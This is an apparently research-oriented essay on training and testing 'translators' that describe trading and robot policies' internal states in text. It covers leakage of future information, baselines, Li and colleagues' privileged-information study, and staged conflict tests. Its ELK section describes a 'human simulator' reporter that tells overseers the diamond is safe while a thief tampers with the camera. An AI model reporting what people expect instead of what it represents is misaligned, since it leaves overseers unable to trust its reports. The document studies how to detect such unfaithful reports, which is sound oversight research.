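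Statistical programs can leak future information less visibly, because some estimate each day's regime from the whole price series, including later days. In the small market with a fixed regime, the probability of the rising regime after three up-days is 0.77. If the program also uses the following three days, it labels the same policy state 0.92 when those days are all up-days and 0.50 when they are all down-days.

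A label should use only data that was available when the policy acted. Chen and colleagues follow this rule in their forecasts, which use a past chart only after the five trading days that follow it are over. Thresholds, such as the volatility that counts as "high", should also come from earlier data. Test episodes should be later than all training episodes, because a random split could put one stock's crash in the training set and another stock's crash on the same day in the test set.

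Language models can also leak information about the future into their descriptions, because they may have read about the events they describe. *Language Model Guided Reinforcement Learning in Quantitative Trading* (Darmanin and Vella, 2025) removed names and dates from news articles before giving them to a model. This helps, but a model might still recognise a famous crash from the size and speed of the fall. Simulated markets avoid the problem, and so do episodes that happened after the model's training data ends.

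### Market narratives from language models

*M3FT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a system that trades four cryptocurrency futures, uses a language model to turn tables of prices and positions into text. Programs first compute quantities such as volatility, correlations and the account's exposure, using only past data. The language model then uses the results to describe the market and give a view on each contract. A program can check these sentences against the computed numbers, as with captions of robot movements.

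*M3FT* gives the text to the trading policy as an input. The four versions with text earned between 4% and 10% on average, while the same two learning methods without text lost 7% and 9%. Each average comes from only four training runs, and the standard deviation between runs was 16 percentage points for the most profitable version, so the difference could be due to chance. Even a reliable gain would not show that the text contains new facts about the market, because the policy already receives the numbers the text is based on. The text may just present those numbers in a form easier to learn from.

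Darmanin and Vella had GPT-4o Mini write a monthly rationale for buying or betting against a stock. Averaged over six stocks, a trading agent that received the model's advice had a Sharpe ratio of 1.10, compared with 0.64 without it. The agent received only the recommended direction and a confidence score, and the language model had news and economic data that the agent lacked. The gain is therefore evidence that the advice helped the agent, but it isn't evidence about the quality of the rationales.

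Ten reviewers scored these rationales 2.65 to 2.80 out of 3. One objected that the model had called a stock "oversold" when a common momentum index stood near 40, although the published prompt sets the threshold at 30. A program could easily catch this kind of error.

A narrative may also contain fewer separate facts than it seems to. Yerra and Allam had GPT-4o score about 40,000 news articles for sentiment, risk, confidence and expected volatility. A single underlying quantity explained 82.1% of the variation in the four scores. Choosing stocks by all four scores was not significantly better than choosing them by sentiment alone. Trading agents did about as well when neutral values replaced the scores, with average Sharpe ratios of 0.91 and 0.92 over 21 training runs.

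These scores describe news rather than numerical states, but narratives about prices could have the same problem. "Sentiment is weak, risk is high and confidence is low" may express one fact in three ways, and a translator trained on such sentences would make three claims whenever h supports only one. None of these studies compared a narrative with a policy's internal state, so there is no direct evidence that such text describes what a trading policy represents.

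### Positions, limits and orders

The account's own records are exact, so a program can describe them without estimating anything. If an account worth $1,000,000 holds $900,000 of one contract and has a $600,000 bet against another, its leverage is (900,000 + 600,000) / 1,000,000 = 1.5. With a limit of 3, the program can write "The account is using half of its permitted leverage." It can also compute that an order for another $200,000 will incur an $80 fee at the 0.04% rate in *M3FT*.

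An exact record can still be the wrong label for a particular h. In Macrì and colleagues' agent, the recurrent network receives only prices, and the holdings enter later, in the network that chooses the trade. Pairs about holdings therefore need states from a later layer. A translator might still infer the holdings from the recurrent state, because the prices it encodes also influenced the agent's earlier purchases.

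Trading limits can make the logged trades differ from what the policy chose. In the simulation that Yerra and Allam use, a rule outside the policy blocks all purchases when an index of market turbulence exceeds 380, and the policy doesn't receive this index. Someone reading the log could conclude that the agent avoids buying in turbulent markets, even if the policy had requested purchases. As with a robot arm's commands, the label for the next action should come from the order the policy requested.

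The market can also change the outcome of an order. If the policy orders 500 shares but only 200 are for sale at its price, "The agent will order 500 shares" is correct and "The agent will buy 500 shares" is not. The number bought can become a label for a later state, once the policy has received it.

A developer can also test what an order depends on by keeping the price history fixed, changing only the holdings and running the policy again. Suppose the policy orders four units when it holds none, and nothing when it holds the maximum of ten. This result supports the label "The agent would buy if it held less" for the state with ten units. The test also works with real price data, because it depends only on the policy's next order and not on how the market would respond.

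## Testing whether the translator reports the policy's state

A translator can answer 90% of held-out questions correctly and still reveal nothing about the policy, because the held-out answers come from the same source as the training answers. To find out whether the translator is reading the internal state h or guessing, a developer has to remove h, replace it, or set up situations in which reading and guessing lead to different answers.

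### Answers that come from the question

Filling in is the easiest error to detect. The developer trains a question-only version of the translator, like the one Das and colleagues used, which receives the same blank vector in place of every h. If the full translator barely beats this version, it has learned almost nothing from the state. Each type of question needs its own comparison, because an average can hide the types on which the two versions score the same.

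The developer can also record states from a copy of the policy with random weights and train a translator on them. Random layers scramble the camera image without erasing it. Ahmed and colleagues recovered many facts about the scene from an untrained copy of π0.5, so a correct description of the scene is weak evidence that the policy learned anything about it.

To test for memorisation, the developer trains a translator on shuffled labels, where all the states from one episode get the answers from another. The translator can learn these wrong pairs only by recognising the episodes. If it reproduces the wrong answers on the test frames, those frames are too similar to the training frames, and the translator trained on the correct answers probably owes some of its score to memorisation too.

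A nearest-neighbour baseline provides a similar check without any training. For each new state, a program finds the most similar state in the training set and copies its description. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* uses this baseline for descriptions of a language model's internal features. The copied descriptions scored 58.5 out of 100 for similarity to the reference descriptions, and the trained model's scored 76.2, so the model had learned to do more than copy from similar examples. Copying would probably do better for a robot arm, because consecutive frames are almost identical.

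### Answers that come from the observation

A translator may correctly say "The bowl is left of the plate" because it recovered the camera image from h and described it. To test for this, the developer trains a second translator that receives the policy's observation (for a policy with memory, everything it has received so far) instead of h. If the second translator does equally well, the test questions can't show that the first one reports anything the policy computed.

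*Cycle consistent activation oracles*, an interim report on a translator for language models, reports finding the problem by reading the translator's outputs. The outputs were often plausible, but most were guesses about the surrounding text and not good descriptions of the state.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers or regressions, to predict hidden facts about a game from the internal state of the language model playing it. For comparison, they trained equally simple predictors on the raw information in the prompt. In one game, the model repeatedly chooses between two actions against an opponent whose strategy it has to infer. The prompt-based predictors came close to the probes for the opponent's strategy, which is little more than a count of past moves. They stayed near chance for the opponent's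 type and for the game's Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. The model had evidently computed something that a linear probe could not have computed from the prompt.

That conclusion depends on the probe being simple. A translator is a large language model and might work out an equilibrium from the payoffs, so beating a linear baseline would prove little. The translator's observation-only baseline should use the same language model, the same pairs and about the same amount of training.

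A good translator can still score below this baseline. If a policy has forgotten the bowl's colour, a translator that reports the policy's state accurately should get fewer colour questions right than a model that looks at the image.

### The study by Li and colleagues

The most thorough use of this baseline is in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, which Li and colleagues revised in May 2026. By privileged information they mean information that is available from a model's internal state but not from its input or by prompting it. They tested two ways of translating the states of language models:

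- Patchscopes needs no training. It inserts the state of one word into a language model's prompt and lets the model continue the text.
- The LatentQA method relies on fine-tuning and reads the states of all the words.

The questions came from six datasets that earlier work had used to evaluate such methods. They were about facts such as a country's currency, an athlete's sport or the company behind a product. For comparison, the same language model answered from the original text without access to internal states. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

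| Language model | Patchscopes | LatentQA method | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 64 | 64 |
| Ministral 8B | 27 | 61 | 68 |

Neither method beat the text-only baseline on average, although the scoring favoured Patchscopes. Patchscopes could insert a state at every layer of the second model, and it was scored as correct if any of the resulting outputs was correct.

The researchers then trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the states. Given the states of all the words, it reproduced the text almost word for word. An ordinary Llama model that answered from the reconstructed text also averaged 64%. A translator could therefore do well on these datasets by recovering the input and answering from its own knowledge.

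#### Facts that only one model knows

To separate the target model's knowledge from the translator's, Li and colleagues invented 72 people, each with a country, a favourite food and four other attributes. They trained the target model, whose states the translator reads, on biographies of these people and interviews with them. In the first version, the attributes suited the names. For example, Mohammad Aziz came from Pakistan. The LatentQA translator named the right country 72% of the time.

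In the second version, the researchers shuffled the attributes, and the target model learned, for example, that Mohammad Aziz came from France. The translator's score fell to 3%. It rose to 94% when the researchers scored the same kind of answers against the original countries, which the target had not learned, so the translator was guessing from the names.

In the third version, both the names and the attributes were made up, such as a person from "Veloria". Both methods scored zero on every attribute, though the target model could complete 50–92% of statements about these people, depending on the attribute. This doesn't prove that the translators missed something in the states, because the input was only "My name is" and a name, which may not cause the target to retrieve a person's favourite food.

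In a more damaging experiment, the researchers taught the translator about the made-up world as well, and the LatentQA method then averaged 24% accuracy over the six attributes. Accuracy was about the same, at 27%, when they replaced the target with a model that knew nothing about that world.

The wording of the question also affected the answers. When the question included a claim that the currency "must be" the shekel, one translator agreed, although the text was about New Zealand.

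Li and colleagues conclude that the usual datasets can show little beyond whether the states retain information about the input. They still consider such translators promising and ask for tests in which the target and the translator have different knowledge. For example, they suggest collecting inputs that the two models would answer differently, then checking whether access to the target's state changes the translator's answer.

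Their experiments used models with 8 billion parameters and did not include newer methods. By contrast, Karvonen and colleagues report that activation oracles uncovered a secret word from a model they had trained to hint at the word but never state it. Such a result counts as privileged information only if a reader of the same text could not guess the word from the hints.

### Which of these findings apply to other policies

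Testing a translator requires an observation-only baseline, whatever the policy. Li and colleagues could give their language model the text, whereas a robot developer has to train a baseline that reads camera images. A poorly trained baseline would make the translator look better than it is.

The translator is a language model, so it may also answer from its own knowledge instead of the policy's state. It may know that bowls usually stand on tables or that a certain chess opening usually leads to a certain plan. The design of the tests on invented people can be reused for robots, although their exact scores don't carry over. A developer could train a policy in a simulated kitchen where the cups are always in the oven, then hide the cups and ask a translator trained on other kitchens where they are. If the arm reaches for the oven but the translator answers "in the cupboard", that would suggest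 the translator is using its own knowledge.

Li and colleagues also found that the LatentQA method scored between 0% and 20% on the six datasets when Ministral had to translate Llama's states. This looks discouraging for chess networks and robots, because their translator always has to read the states of a different kind of model. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have been inadequate, and LLAMIA's results show that a language model can use a chess engine's state.

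Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, also got good results across model families. In their system, one model turns the state into text without seeing a question, and a separate model answers questions from that text alone. With a small Qwen model reading Llama's states, the system scored 0.62 out of 1, compared with 0.49 for the best earlier method. If an answer is wrong, a developer can check whether the intermediate text contained the fact. Leading questions can't influence the intermediate text, which would be useful for any policy.

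The objection by Li and colleagues still applies to this system, however, because training rewards the first model for recovering the input. The text also became repetitive. In 37% of the Qwen model's outputs, at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats.

### What a system knows and what a person would believe

All these baselines score answers against the labels, so they can't detect substitution. Christiano and colleagues imagined two reporters, a direct translator and a human simulator, that show why detecting it is difficult. The system that guards the diamond might represent what is at every point in space, while a person thinks in terms such as "the diamond is in the vault". The direct translator would use the system's representation to work out whether the diamond is in the vault. The human simulator would predict how a person would judge the video. If a thief tampers with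 the camera, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

Training only on situations simple enough for people to judge correctly doesn't help, because the two reporters agree in those situations. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a reply on the blog Astral Codex Ten, concludes that a coin flip might as well decide which reporter the training produces. Another reply, the LessWrong post *Article review discovering latent knowledge Burns Ye et al*, argues that ordinary language models already have a version of the problem. They produce probable text whether or not it matches the information they have learned, so in the extreme case a model could write, in Danish, that it can't speak Danish.

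Christiano and colleagues also consider several ways to collect richer training data and argue that none solves the problem. By their strict standard, a method fails if they can describe any plausible system for which it would not work, including systems whose plans people can't follow. A developer testing a robot arm has an easier task because they can stage the deception themselves, so they know what happened, what the labeller saw and what the policy saw.

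### Staging a conflict

Psychologists use a similar test with children, called the Sally-Anne task. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look. *Joint Inference of States, Robot Knowledge, and Human (False-)Beliefs* (2020) includes 200 questions of this kind about what people in videos believe. In a test of a translator, the policy takes Sally's place, and the translator has to report the policy's state even when it doesn't match the world.

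The test needs a policy with memory, because one that receives only the current image has no record of a hidden object. *Out of Sight, Still in Mind* (2023) describes a suitable robot system. After the robot puts an apple into a pitcher and moves the pitcher, the system can still predict where the apple is.

A conflict case for the bowl could work as follows:

1. The policy sees the bowl on a shelf.
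2. A screen blocks the policy's camera, and a helper moves the bowl to a cupboard. The labeller's video ends here.
3. The helper moves the bowl again, this time to the sink.
4. The translator receives h and answers the question "Where is the bowl?"

| Answer | What it matches |
|---|---|
| "On the shelf" | The policy's last view of the bowl |
| "In the cupboard" | The labeller's belief |
| "In the sink" | The true position |

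Nothing behind the screen affects h, so the translator can't detect the moves. It can answer "in the cupboard" only by guessing, for example because most hidden bowls in its training labels were in the cupboard. A conflict set should therefore include hiding places that were common in training. If the places are all new, a translator that tends to report the usual place instead of the policy's belief may still appear to pass.

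But the policy may have learned the same habit and represent the bowl as being in the cupboard. To check this, the developer lets the arm act and records where it reaches. The developer should also run each case a second time without moving the bowl. The policy's inputs are the same in both runs, so the translator's answers should be the same too. If they differ systematically, information is leaking, perhaps through a shadow at the edge of the screen.

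Sometimes the right answer is that an object's location is unknown. *MindPower* (2025) contains scenes in which someone carries an object out of a kitchen while the camera stays there, so an observer can tell that the object has gone but not where it went. A conflict set needs such cases too, because a translator that always names the last visible place would get them wrong.

#### When the instruction conflicts with habit

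Other conflicts don't require hiding anything. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept ten simulated scenes unchanged but changed the instruction to name a different object that was visible and within reach. The four policies they tested went for the original object in 86.5–98.3% of trials and for the newly named one in only 0.5–13.0%. On a physical robot, two policies went for the original object in 81% and 94% of trials.

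These trials would be a good test of the translator's answers about the next action. Suppose the instruction is now to pick up the barbecue sauce, but the arm is heading for the tomato sauce. A translator that predicts "the arm will pick up the barbecue sauce" is reporting the instruction. On ordinary episodes, that translator would be scored as correct, because the arm normally heads for the object named in the instruction.

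### Facts that the labels never mention

To find an omission, the developer needs a fact that the training labels leave out. If the labels never mention colour but the simulator records it, the developer can train a linear probe to predict the bowl's colour from h and test it on new episodes. Suppose the probe is right 95% of the time, while the same kind of probe on an untrained policy is right 55% of the time. Suppose also that the translator identifies the colour no more accurately than its question-only version. Then the trained policy's state contains the colour in an accessible form, and the translator fails to report it.

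If the probe fails, the colour may be absent from h, or h may encode it in a way that a linear probe can't use. A more powerful probe might find the colour, but it might also predict it from other information, such as the room.

Developers can only probe for facts they think of. A sparse autoencoder can suggest more, since Ahmed and colleagues found names for only a few dozen of 16,384 features in OpenVLA. Developers could look at the frames in which an unnamed feature is active, guess what they have in common, and train a probe for it on new episodes. They could then add the missing fact to the translator's training labels. They should permanently leave some known facts out of the labels so that they can still measure how the translator handles facts it wasn't trained to report.

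### Changing the state

A translator may report something that h contains but the policy doesn't use. To test for this, the developer can edit h as in the experiments that produce intervention labels, but give the edited h to both the translator and the rest of the policy. The table shows the possible results when the edit changes the bowl's represented position from left to right.

| | The arm now goes right | The arm still goes left |
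|---|---|---|
| The text now puts the bowl on the right | The translator probably reads something the policy uses | The translator reads something that doesn't control this action |
| The text still puts the bowl on the left | The translator misses something the policy uses | The edit may be too small or in the wrong place |

Random edits of the same size should not produce these changes. Ahmed and colleagues also used this control when they steered the arm. The edit should also be as narrow as one used for an intervention label. Otherwise, the text may respond to one changed quantity and the arm to another. The nearby negatives in Press and Golubev's chess tests serve a similar purpose because they keep most of the board the same.

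A description of a policy's beliefs often doesn't match its actions. When Sobotka and colleagues pushed a language model's state towards a particular belief about the game, its choice of action changed only slightly. In about 95% of games, the model would have earned more by acting optimally on the beliefs the probes found in its state. "The opponent will probably choose A" could therefore report the state correctly but explain the model's move poorly.

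Jiang and colleagues found a similar gap in robots. A linear probe identified the newly named object almost perfectly from the policy's vectors for the instruction. The instruction contains the object's name, so this is unsurprising, but it confirms that the information was present while the arm went elsewhere. The policies did not ignore language altogether, since replacing the whole instruction with a random sentence lowered π0.5's success on these tasks from 98% to 65%. A causal test should therefore measure the specific action that the text describes, such as which object the arm picks up, not just whether the behaviour changes.

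### An invented example

Suppose a developer trains a translator on simulator labels to report where a bowl is, then tests it on 1,000 ordinary questions and 300 conflict cases. In each conflict case, the policy sees the bowl on a shelf, and a helper then moves it to a cupboard behind a screen.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Question only | 62% correct |
| Observation only | 88% correct |
| State | 90% correct |
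| Conflict cases in which the translator names the cupboard | 240 of 300 (80%) |

The first result means that guessing is right 62% of the time, so the translator's 90% is 28 percentage points better than guessing. That improvement must come from something that varies with h, but it doesn't show whether the translator reports the policy's own representation or a copy of the camera image.

The observation-only score is 2 points lower. If the two scores came from separate samples of 1,000 questions, the 95% interval for the difference would be about 2 ± 2.7 points, which includes zero. Because both versions answered the same questions, the developer can compare them on only the questions that exactly one got right. If the state version was right on 60 of these and the observation version on 40, the difference is still barely distinguishable from chance. Even a perfect translator would get similar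 scores if the policy represented every scene correctly, so ordinary questions can't show whether the translator reports the policy's state.

In the conflict cases, the translator named a place where the policy never saw the bowl 80% of the time. The 95% interval is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 300) = 0.045

or plus or minus 4.5 points. This assumes 300 independent cases. If the developer made ten versions of each of 30 kitchens, the uncertainty would be larger.

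The developer can conclude that the translator's answers in such cases do not simply repeat what the policy saw. If the arm reaches for the shelf in nearly all of the 240 cases, the translator is reporting the usual hiding place instead of the policy's belief. If the arm reaches for the cupboard, the policy has probably learned where hidden bowls go, and "in the cupboard" may be a correct report.

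Suppose the arm does reach for the shelf. The developer relabels the training data with the place where the policy last saw the bowl and retrains the translator, which now names the cupboard in only 9 of 300 new conflict cases. This is an improvement, but the translator may have learned to report where the policy last saw the bowl, whether or not the policy still remembers it. To check, the developer could leave the screen up until the arm no longer reaches for the shelf. If the translator still answers "on the shelf", it may be reporting a memory that the policy has lost, or one that remains in h but no longer guides the arm. A probe for the bowl's last position could help distinguish these cases. Passing this test would show only that the translator can report where the policy represents a bowl. Its explanations of why the gripper closes would need separate tests.
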